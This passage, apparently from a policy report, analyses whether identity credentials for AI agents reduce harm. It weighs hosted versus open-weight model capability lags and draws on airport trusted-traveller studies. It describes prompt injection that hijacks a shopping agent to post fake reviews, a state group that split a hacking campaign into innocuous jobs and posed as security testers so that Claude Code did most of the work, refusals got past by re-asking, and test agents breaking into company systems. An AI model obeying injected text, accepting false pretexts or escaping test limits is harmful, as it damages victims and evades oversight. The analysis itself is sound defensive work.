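Company tests are not typical of agent activity, and most people who run an agent will never run 1,200 of them. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a more ordinary case, in which a recommendation agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums. The harm an ID prevents in that case depends on how fast each party acts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent reaches five new forums an hour and its user notices the problem after a day. Without an ID, it spams 120 forums before the user stops it. With an ID, three forums complain to the provider within three hours, the provider sees that the complaints concern one agent, and it shuts the agent down an hour later, after 20 forums. But if the provider leaves the complaints unread for 36 hours, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's email, the user still stops the agent after 120 forums and the ID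 doesn't reduce the harm.

The ID also has to distinguish one customer's agent from another's, or the provider will lose time searching its logs for the one at fault. The provider must also be able to stop that agent, which it can do if the agent runs on its servers or calls its hosted model. When a self-hosted agent uses an open-weight model, only the operator or the company that rents out the machine can stop it, so the ID needs to lead to one of them.

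An attacker can also take over an honest user's agent. Agents sometimes follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the web pages, emails and documents they read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A user might ask an agent to compare kettles, and a dishonest seller's page might contain text that makes the agent post fake reviews on other shops' sites. Those shops would see valid signatures from a legitimate provider. This traffic raises the infiltration rate, *q*, even though the seller has neither opened an account with the provider nor obtained a key.

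In that case the credential leads to a victim, the user whose agent the seller took over. It still lets the shops report the session so that the provider can halt it. If several users' agents misbehave after reading the same page, the provider can compare their logs, find the page and keep its other agents away from it. This stops the seller from using the same trick on that provider's customers, even though the seller may remain anonymous. A shop that permanently banned each user would punish people for someone else's fraud and leave the page in place.

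### What incident records cannot show

Nobody can tell from the 2026 cases what share of harm comes from operators who would comply, because criminals who run agents on rented machines do not publish reports on their incidents. The cases became public because companies searched their records and published what they found, or because a journalist did. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and Google confirmed its case after a newspaper story. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

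Public databases have the same bias. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for events between April and July. It is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's own announcement. Even the companies' own records have gaps. Anthropic admits that it had generally run automated reviews only after tests were over, and only on a sample of the transcripts. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such events systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

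Records can also understate the harm from compliant operators. Between 16 and 20 July, an incident count would have listed the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of an unknown attacker with an unknown model. It was reclassified as harm from a compliant operator only because OpenAI came forward. Other unsolved intrusions may also involve compliant operators, though no public information indicates how many.

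Anthropic, unusually, reports the total number of test runs. Six of its 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from hacking tests with reduced safeguards and an accidentally open connection, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from someone's shopping agent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. If they are right, ordinary customers' agents should cause fewer incidents of this kind, but neither report includes an outside test of that claim.

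The size of the harm matters as well as the number of incidents. Cyprus Mail lists the Medicare case alongside earlier Australian data breaches, including those at the health insurer Medibank, which exposed the data of about 9.7 million people, and the prescription service MediSecure, which affected 12.9 million. The newspaper doesn't attribute either breach to an AI agent. No one has found that the Medicare agent took any patient records, and Anthropic's most serious case involved several hundred rows of data. The premise that hostile operators cause most of the harm may well be correct if harm means stolen personal data. But the disclosed cases show that agents with compliant operators have caused some harm, including the compromise of a major company's production systems in at least one case.

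## How much capable agent activity runs on hosted frontier services?

One reply to the objection that bad actors will opt out is that identity schemes still cover the agents that matter most. The most capable models run on the servers of a few large companies, which could give a credential to every agent that uses them. An attacker who wanted the best tools would then have to go through one of those companies. Every disclosed case in the 2026 break-ins involved a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which is consistent with this argument. But the argument holds only if attackers need those models and a company that knows who is behind an agent can pass that information to the websites the agent visits.

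### What the usage figures count

A share of agent activity can mean a share of tokens, web requests, tasks, spending or harm. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose one agent checks a shop's prices once a minute, while another spends the day studying a flaw in a bank's software and then breaks in with a few requests. The first agent sends nearly all the web requests, but the second uses most of the tokens and does all the harm.

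The best public data are token counts from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied about 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models handled roughly a third of usage by late 2025. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures from a sample of about 0.1% of requests between 14 June and 11 October 2026. In that sample, open-weight models handled 69% of all tokens and 72% of the tokens spent on agent tasks, such as planning a job or carrying out a workflow.

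Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, handled only 24% of the agent-task tokens but accounted for 74% of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about nine times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), by three of the same economists, cites an estimate that open-weight models handled 48% of tokens and finds that they earned about 15% of the dollars. Customers presumably pay more because they expect better work, so spending is probably a better guide than tokens to where the hardest tasks go.

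Neither figure gives the share of agents on hosted models, because companies host open-weight models too. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, so every agent in its data reaches its model through an account. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and can withdraw it, but a customer banned by one host of an open-weight model can find another host or run the same model on a rented machine.

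Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which understates the use of closed models. They also exclude people who run models on their own machines, which understates the use of open ones, and it is unclear which omission is larger. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the platform as a representative view of large-scale use, but three of the five work for OpenRouter, and its customers are people who want to switch between models.

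Much of this activity also never reaches a stranger's website. Borri and colleagues count a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling an outside tool. By that definition, the agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. But the tool may only read a file or run code on the customer's own computer. Web search accounted for 1% of the sampled tokens. Other tasks must also involve websites, but token counts don't measure how often.

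Cloudflare can count the requests that reach websites but usually can't see which model generated them. Business surveys count firms, so a bank with one trial agent may count as much as a bank with ten thousand agents. The closest thing to a count of harmful activity is a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only the customers that one provider caught.

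| Measurement | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues, late 2025 | All tokens on OpenRouter | About one-third on open-weight models | Direct purchases from providers; models on private machines |
| Borri and colleagues, June to October 2026 | Tokens on agent tasks | 72% open-weight, 24% closed | The same, and whether the agent contacted a website |
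| Borri and colleagues, same sample | Spending on agent tasks | 25% open-weight, 74% closed | The same, and any link between price and harm |
| Cloudflare's published figures, 2026 | Web requests | Bots send more than half; agent requests up by over 1,700% | The agents' share of requests; the model behind each agent |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts banned for cyber misuse | 832 | Undetected misuse; every other provider |

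### When the model is hosted and the agent is not

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on a home computer and asks it to find a cheap flight. OpenClaw fetches a page from an airline over the home internet connection and sends the text to a hosted model through the user's account. The model replies with an instruction to, say, open another page or fill in a form. OpenClaw carries it out and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

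The model's provider sees the account, the user's request and the text of the airline's pages, while the airline sees only a visitor on a home connection. The provider may also know the customer's name and card number, because someone has to pay for the model. But the provider never contacts the airline, so it has no request to sign.

OpenRouter's agentic figures mostly describe arrangements in which OpenRouter supplies access to the model and the customer's software carries out each tool call on a machine the customer chooses. So even if every capable agent used a hosted frontier model, most of their web traffic could still reach websites without a credential.

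| Set-up | Who has an account for the operator or user | What the website sees without a credential | Who could issue one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs both agent and model, as with ChatGPT agent | The provider | The provider's network | The provider, which can sign each request itself |
| Self-hosted agent calls a hosted closed model, as OpenClaw can | The model's provider | A home, office or rented connection | The operator, a registry, or the model's provider if it offers credentials to account holders |
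| Self-hosted agent uses a remote browser and a hosted model | The browser company and the model's provider, each with its own records | The browser company's network | The browser company, which can sign each request |
| Self-hosted agent calls an open-weight model through a host | The host or a go-between such as OpenRouter | A home, office or rented connection | The operator, a registry, the host or the go-between |
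| Operator runs both the agent and an open-weight model | A machine-rental company, or nobody | A home, office or rented connection | The operator or a registry |

A model provider could reach self-hosted agents by giving each account holder a short-lived credential that the agent attaches to its web requests. An airline with a complaint could then send the credential to the provider, which could find and suspend the account.

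The credential would verify the account but not the origin of the request. A user could attach it to a request written by a different model or typed by a person. The provider could search its logs for the airline's page, but the page would be there only if the software had sent it to the model. An attacker could also omit the credential and keep using the model.

This weakens the reply considerably, because in a mixed set-up an attacker can opt out of the identified tier and still use the best model. Opting out would disadvantage the attacker only if websites restricted unidentified agents, or if model providers served only software that signs its requests to websites. A provider would struggle to enforce the second condition, since it can't see what a customer's program sends to anyone else.

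The provider's account records are still useful after an attack. For example, the canary method of Chocron and colleagues relies on them and can work even when the agent has no credential. But that coverage comes from the provider's own monitoring, which would exist without any scheme for identifying agents to websites.

### How far open-weight models trail

Whether attackers need a hosted closed model depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

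For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the most recent date whose leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of recalculations.

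That test is generous, and the average lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so Kimi could pass the generous test against Gemini but fail the stricter one.

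Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the index can't include them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that Epoch's index and similar US government comparisons test models in simple, standard set-ups. Developers train models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code, so the scores may not accurately reflect how well the models perform as agents.

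Skill at attacking computers matters more here than general ability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's earlier tests, on models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months.

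AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, in a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and the simulated networks have no defenders.

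Newer results suggest a lag towards the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The higher estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

A particular ability can also spread faster or slower than the average. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in capability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Epoch AI also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

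Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model was slated for open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of it by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best publicly released closed models.

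### What a lag of a few months covers

Suppose a hosted closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 May. For those four months, anyone who wants the ability needs access to the hosted model, and its provider may notice and ban them. From May, an attacker can download the open-weight model instead. By then hosted models probably have newer abilities, and the same four-month lag applies to those. Providers can therefore always monitor the use of some dangerous abilities, but each one only until an open-weight model matches it.

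The share of misuse that must go through hosted services depends on how long an ability stays useful to attackers. If it stays useful for *T* months, attackers use it at a steady rate, and open-weight models trail by *L* months, that share is *L/T*. With an illustrative useful life of 24 months, the share is about 17% for a four-month lag and about 29% for a seven-month lag. Attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do. If they start *a* months after its release, the share falls to (*L* − *a*)/(*T* − *a*), which is about 9% for a four-month lag and a two-month delay.

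Coverage here means only that attackers must go through a provider that can monitor and ban them, and some misuse gets past the provider anyway. But the formula also leaves out what defenders do during the lag. AISI calls it "a preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same abilities freely. If those repairs cut the useful life from 24 months to 12, total misuse falls and the four-month lag covers a third of it.

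Defenders may not get security fixes to users before attackers exploit the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates with them. An attacker can now do this with a downloaded model, and no provider can prevent it by closing an account.

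The lag matters most to attackers whose plans depend on the newest abilities. Someone who tests stolen card numbers or writes fake reviews can manage with an older model and has a financial reason to use one. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but that hardly matters for simple abuse.

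Coverage can also decline gradually after a developer releases a model's weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which is far too many for an ordinary home computer. Many people who want to use it will rent a machine or pay a host, and a host that watches for abuse can close their accounts. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. An attacker can then run a model with the same capability at home, without an account.

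Developers can lengthen the covered period a little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while the company tested and strengthened its controls. But a developer can't recall published weights, and users can strip out the safeguards. AISI found the safeguards weak even when left in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

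### Attackers who used hosted models

AI companies' threat reports show that at least some capable attackers still choose hosted models over ones they could run privately. Without such attackers, the coverage window would have little practical value. One of them is the Chinese state-sponsored group mentioned earlier, which used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

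The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Human operators chose a target, and the system split the attack into small jobs, such as mapping a network or testing stolen passwords, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people approved decisions such as whether to exploit a flaw or what data to take.

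Anthropic could respond because the group needed accounts. Over ten days, it banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But its safeguards had not stopped the campaign from starting, and it detected the campaign only because the activity was sustained.

The case is evidence that provider accounts matter, but much weaker evidence for agent credentials. The group used Claude Code in a framework that ran commands on dedicated penetration-testing systems with ordinary open-source hacking tools, so a victim would have had no reason to see Anthropic's name in its logs. The group could have used Claude while staying outside any identified tier. Requiring credentials at the victims' sites would also have done little to stop someone breaking in through a software flaw, which bypasses the rules for visitors.

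Since GTG-1002, other government hackers, as well as criminals, have used hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, an exploit-production workshop run by Chinese undergraduates, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters.

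The cases Anthropic has reported don't show what proportion of capable attackers use hosted models. In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2025 report that it can see only how people use Claude. The break-ins at Mexican government bodies involved two companies' models, so neither company's logs would have recorded the whole operation.

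### If hosted services become stricter

Attackers can respond to tighter identity checks by moving to an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits, while GLM-5.3 is available to anyone under a licence that allows almost any use. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has made the debate about restricting models such as Anthropic's Mythos moot. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

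The OpenRouter data hint that security work has already moved to open-weight models. In Borri and colleagues' sample, these models accounted for 87% of the tokens used for security audits and 57% of the spending. Audits were the only type of task on which customers spent more on open-weight models than on closed ones. Closed models may have refused the work, or customers may have wanted to avoid registering, but audits also use many tokens, which gives customers a reason to choose cheaper models. Audits made up only 0.4% of requests, and most of the customers requesting them may have been defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

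Uren's conclusion goes too far if attackers who leave hosted frontier services get a worse tool. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, and Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones suggest that the difference can decide whether an attack succeeds. But the provider can no longer see attackers who leave, and losing that visibility can do more harm than their weaker tool prevents.

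The results on The Last Ones give a rough idea of when driving attackers off hosted services reduces harm. Suppose an attacker tries ten similar networks and breaks into six with a hosted closed model, or one with an open-weight model. If the hosted provider never notices, driving the attacker to the open-weight model prevents five break-ins. If the provider would have stopped half of the six, the switch prevents only two. If the provider would have stopped more than five-sixths of them, a rule that drives the attacker away increases harm.

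These odds come from a simulation without defenders, and the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. No provider publishes the share of attacks it stops. When open-weight and closed models do a task equally well, fewer attackers need to switch to open-weight models before strict registration does more harm than good, because they lose nothing by switching and the provider can no longer stop their attacks. Strict registration therefore makes most sense for abilities that open-weight models still lack, and the case for it weakens as they catch up.

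## Can sorting honest agents make the others easier to catch?

A website that looks for malicious agents spends most of its effort on honest ones, because honest ones are far more common. If the honest agents identify themselves with credentials, the site can stop examining them and put that effort into the remaining traffic. It might then catch more attackers even if no attacker ever takes a credential.

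A hypothetical site shows how large the effect could be. It receives 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector, a program that scores every session, flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the honest ones. That produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms a day, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. The site's staff have time to review 1,000 flags a day, chosen at random, so they catch about 83 malicious sessions.

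Now 80% of the honest sessions move into the identified tier, no attackers follow them, and the site stops checking that tier. That leaves 199,800 honest sessions outside it, along with the same 1,000 malicious ones, so the malicious share rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The detector still flags 900 attacks but raises only 1,998 false alarms. About 31% of its flags are correct, so the same staff catch about 311 attacks.

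The tier doesn't improve the detector. The site catches more attacks only because its reviewers didn't have time to check every flag before. A site that could already review all 10,890 flags would catch 900 attacks a day with or without the tier. The tier would only save it 7,992 unnecessary reviews.

Many sites have no reviewers and block whatever the detector flags, so they are limited by how many honest customers they are willing to turn away. The invented site would have blocked 9,990 honest sessions a day before sorting and 1,998 after. If it is still willing to block 9,990, it can make the detector stricter until it flags 5% of the honest sessions outside the tier. The stricter detector should catch some of the 100 attacks it used to miss, but the site would then block honest agents without a credential five times as often as before.

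The gain is also small until participation is high. The reviewers catch 91 attacks instead of 83 when the participation rate is 10%, 153 when it is 50%, and 643 when it is 95%. Most honest agents probably don't sign their requests, so sites have probably had very little of this benefit so far.

### How much infiltration cancels the gain

Some attackers will get into the tier, and the site has stopped looking there. To find how many it can tolerate, let *H* be the number of honest sessions and *M* the number of malicious ones. The detector flags a share *d* of the malicious sessions and a share *f* of the honest ones, and staff review *R* flags. Before sorting, they catch

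*R* × *dM* / (*dM* + *fH*)

attacks. After sorting, (1 − *q*)*M* malicious and (1 − *s*)*H* honest sessions remain outside the tier. Putting these into the same formula and dividing the top and bottom by (1 − *q*) gives

*R* × *dM* / (*dM* + *fH* × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*)).

Only the false-alarm term has changed. It shrinks, and the reviewers catch more, when *q* is below *s*, so the tier has to take in a larger share of the honest traffic than of the malicious traffic.

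Without a tier, the invented site's reviewers catch 83 attackers. With a tier and *s* at 80%, they catch more than that even if half the attackers get into the tier, because they catch 184 of the others. They catch 83 if 80% of attackers get in, and 43 if 90% do.

The rule applies only if reviewers are still short of time after sorting. A site with reviewers to spare gains nothing from a shorter queue, so letting attackers into an unchecked tier only reduces the number it catches. Even with an infiltration rate of 10%, it would catch 810 attacks instead of 900. The rule also counts attacks rather than damage, and a trusted attacker may do more damage than an untrusted one.

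### The airport version

Airport security has the same problem, with passengers instead of sessions. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer* reports that Sheldon Jacobson and Adrian Lee found that intensively screening every passenger makes the system less secure because it overstretches the screeners. The alternative is a trusted-traveller programme, in which passengers who apply and pass a background check get lighter screening. This frees staff to screen everyone else more closely.

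*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), a study for the research organisation RAND, models such a programme using a formula from the military theory of search. In the formula, the chance of detecting an attacker is 1 − e^(−*r*), where *r* is the effort that screeners spend on each person, so each extra minute of searching adds less to that chance than the one before. The model keeps total effort fixed, and whatever effort screeners save on trusted travellers goes to screening everyone else.

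In their example, screening catches 60% of attackers before the programme starts. Half of all travellers then become trusted, and screeners halve the effort they spend on each of them. Effort per person in the ordinary line rises by half. Detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line and rises to about 75% in the ordinary one.

If all the attackers are in the ordinary line, detection rises from 60% to 75%. If a share *q* of them are in the trusted line, overall detection is 37% × *q* + 75% × (1 − *q*), which equals the original 60% when *q* is about 39%. Above that share, the programme lets more attackers through than uniform screening did.

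The invented website could tolerate infiltration up to its participation rate, which would be 50% here, but the airport can't tolerate that much because screening effort has diminishing returns. Moving effort from the trusted line to the ordinary line lowers detection by 23 percentage points in the trusted line but raises it by only 15 in the ordinary line. The website's reviewers didn't face diminishing returns, since the last flag they opened was as likely to be an attack as the first.

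A smaller transfer of effort loses less to diminishing returns. By the same formula, the break-even is about 48% if screeners cut effort on trusted travellers by only 10%, and about 33% if they cut it by 75%. Defenders with poor detection have more to gain from sorting and can tolerate more infiltration. If screeners halve their effort on trusted travellers, an airport that initially catches 40% of attackers breaks even at about 44%, while one that catches 80% breaks even at about 31%.

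### What happens when attackers apply

Jackson and colleagues then let attackers apply for trusted status. The table gives their results for 100 attempts a year at an airport system that catches 80% of attackers, so 20 get through when there is no programme. The ordinary background check rejects 70% of attackers who apply and 20% of innocent applicants. The better check rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent applicants.

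| Attackers who apply | 10% of travellers apply, ordinary check | 25% apply, ordinary check | 50% apply, ordinary check | 50% apply, better check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| A quarter | 20.0 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Half | 20.0 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 13.3 |

Sorting helps only when *q* is below *s*, which explains where the benefit disappears. If a quarter of travellers apply and the check rejects a fifth of them, *s* is 20%. If all the attackers apply and the check rejects 70% of them, *q* is 30%, so no amount of sorting helps. If half of travellers apply instead, *s* rises to 40% and sorting helps a little.

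These are the best results the programme could achieve, and they depend on choosing exactly the right cut in screening. When half of travellers and all attackers apply, the right cut lowers the number who get through from 20 to 19.6. With a 75% cut, the same formula gives about 26. People running a real programme don't know what share of attackers have applied, so they could find the right cut only by luck. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to aim for conditions in which every plausible cut beats the starting point, and they call the alternative "policy regret".

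Higher participation and better vetting both help create those conditions, but they can conflict because expensive or intrusive checks deter honest people. When nearly all attackers apply, the check may have to reject more than 95% of them before it is safe to cut screening deeply. In the model, a failed application is free, but a real price of entry would keep some attackers from applying.

Two other assumptions may make the programme look better than it is. The first is that attackers keep coming to the checkpoint however good it gets, when some would choose another target. The second is that screeners spend every hour they save searching someone else. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), overall security can improve even if some attackers get into the programme, but only if the savings go to screening other passengers and many people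 take part. The same is true for a website's fraud team.

### Why the tier still needs checks

Attackers can exploit a trusted group without joining it. In 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a timed bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge, and no background check on her would have found it. Jackson and colleagues cite that case to argue that screeners should never cut effort on trusted travellers by more than 75%, a figure they admit is arbitrary. Removing all screening would also let attackers bring bigger weapons, since they would not risk being caught at the checkpoint.

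Prompt injection lets a stranger use an honest person's agent, much as Nezar Hindawi used his girlfriend in 1986 to carry a bomb she didn't know about. A site that examines only unidentified agents won't detect this.

A trusted traveller can also turn to terrorism after passing the check. Jackson and colleagues suggest one or two extra background checks a year, at unpredictable times, and estimate that these could double or triple the cost per member. But an AI agent's operator can replace the model behind it in an afternoon, so an annual review would be close to useless for agents.

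Websites have an advantage over airports because they can leave a detector running on identified sessions for almost nothing and save only on human reviews. An airport that keeps a quarter of its usual screening for trusted travellers has to pay people to do it.

### Attackers who learn whom the system trusts

Two MIT students, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), sharply criticized passenger sorting in *Carnival Booth*. They studied the Computer-Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999. CAPS scored each passenger against a secret profile of likely terrorists and flagged the highest scorers for extra scrutiny. Airports also picked a few passengers at random.

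Although the profile was secret, passengers could tell whether guards had searched their bags. A terrorist group could therefore send unarmed members on ordinary flights and note whose bags weren't searched. If a member made several trips without a search, the group could send him on the real attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an airport can give 8% of passengers extra scrutiny. If it picks all of them at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of being picked, whatever he does. If it uses the profile to pick 6% and picks the other 2% at random, an attacker who knows that he doesn't match the profile has only a 2% chance. They also assumed that extra scrutiny catches 75% of attackers and the ordinary metal detector catches 25%. The random system then catches 29% of attackers, and the profiling system catches 26% of those who have tested it thoroughly.

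The two students simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile quality and number of test flights. After four test flights without extra scrutiny, a terrorist was more likely to get through under profiling than under random selection, and after six the profile was useless. More accurate profiles made little difference. But each score in the simulation belonged to a fixed person, and the students had to invent the bell curves for the scores because the real ones were secret.

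A gap of three percentage points is small, and it depends on invented detection rates. The argument about learning is stronger, and it applies fairly well to agents. An attacker can open accounts with several providers, send a harmless session from each to the target site, and see which ones get through without a challenge. Each test costs a few cents instead of an air fare. However, a passenger always notices a search, while a site can review a session's records without alerting the agent's operator, so these tests can't show an attacker which agents the site is watching.

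Random checks are the natural response, because testing can't reveal who will be next. But reviewing a random 2% of identified sessions on the invented site would take about 16,000 reviews a day, and staff can do only 1,000. Spot checks on websites therefore have to start with the sessions that the detector flags inside the tier.

Suppose half of the attackers have got into the tier, and the site spends 100 of its 1,000 reviews on random flags from it. Those 100 reviews find about five attacks a day, and the other 900 find about 165 outside the tier, so the total drops from 184 to about 171. The site catches 13 fewer attacks a day, but it makes the tier less safe for attackers. It also learns how bad the infiltration is, because a month of spot checks finds about 160 attacks where it expected none. Without those checks, the site couldn't estimate *q*, so it couldn't know whether its tier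 was doing harm.

Chakrabarti and Strauss emphasize better basic checks for everyone even more. They calculate that if ordinary screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, the random system would catch about 43% overall. That is more than they could catch by choosing the 8% who get extra screening more cleverly.

### What PreCheck showed

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) built a trusted-traveller programme anyway, starting PreCheck at four airports in October 2011. By March 2015, PreCheck had enrolled more than a million people. The evidence for the programme comes from models, because attempts to bomb airliners are too rare for anyone to measure its effect on them.

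Mark Stewart and John Mueller produced the most detailed estimates. In their 2016 analysis, whose summary is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*, they found a very small gain. If half of all passengers use PreCheck, the risk of a successful bombing by a terrorist organisation falls by a further 0.056%. Under most realistic assumptions the programme reduces risk, perhaps by as much as 1%, and under the worst it increases risk by about 0.1%. Sending some PreCheck passengers to the ordinary line at random makes little difference.

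In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) look at the checkpoint alone. They estimate that PreCheck lowers the chance of stopping an attacker by nearly 40% among low-risk passengers and raises it by close to 30% among high-risk ones. With half of passengers in the programme, they estimate that the checkpoint as a whole stops 30% of attackers instead of 25%. These figures imply that roughly one attacker in seven would end up in the PreCheck line. The gain would disappear if that share rose to a little over 40%.

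The gain looks tiny in the overall figures because the checkpoint is only one of 18 layers in the model, along with police work, other passengers and the chance that the bomb fails. Together the layers stop 93.1% of attempts by a determined organisation. If the checkpoint still stopped 25%, the total would be about 92.6%. A website may have only two or three layers, in which case better detection in one of them would matter more.

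Stewart and Mueller's rates are judgements, because they had little data. They rated many of the layers in words and converted the words into percentages. On their scale "probably not" means 25%, which is also the rate they give the checkpoint before PreCheck. Readers of Schneier's blog raised this objection in 2016, and one added that the TSA would more likely cut staff than have them search other passengers more thoroughly.

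*Using Risk-Based Security to Quantify the Number of Firearms Missed* starts from real data on the guns that screeners find, and suggests that more PreCheck screening may reduce the number of risky guns they miss. But it defines a risky gun as one carried by a passenger outside PreCheck and assumes that such guns come only through the ordinary lanes, so *q* is zero by definition.

The real *q* was above zero. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that a convicted felon who had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group had gone through the PreCheck line, according to The Daily Signal's *1 Million Reasons for PreCheck's Success* (2015). The felon had never applied for PreCheck, but the TSA's automated risk rules had granted the status anyway. A provider that signs every request similarly gives a credential to customers who never asked for one.

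The TSA also deliberately sent passengers who had not enrolled through the fast lanes if behaviour-detection officers and sniffer dogs found nothing suspicious. *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes this practice, which was called "managed inclusion". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the TSA had not tested how well the whole process worked. A large website under pressure to raise its participation rate could likewise open its trusted tier to agents whose operators nobody has vetted.

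### Agents that look like people

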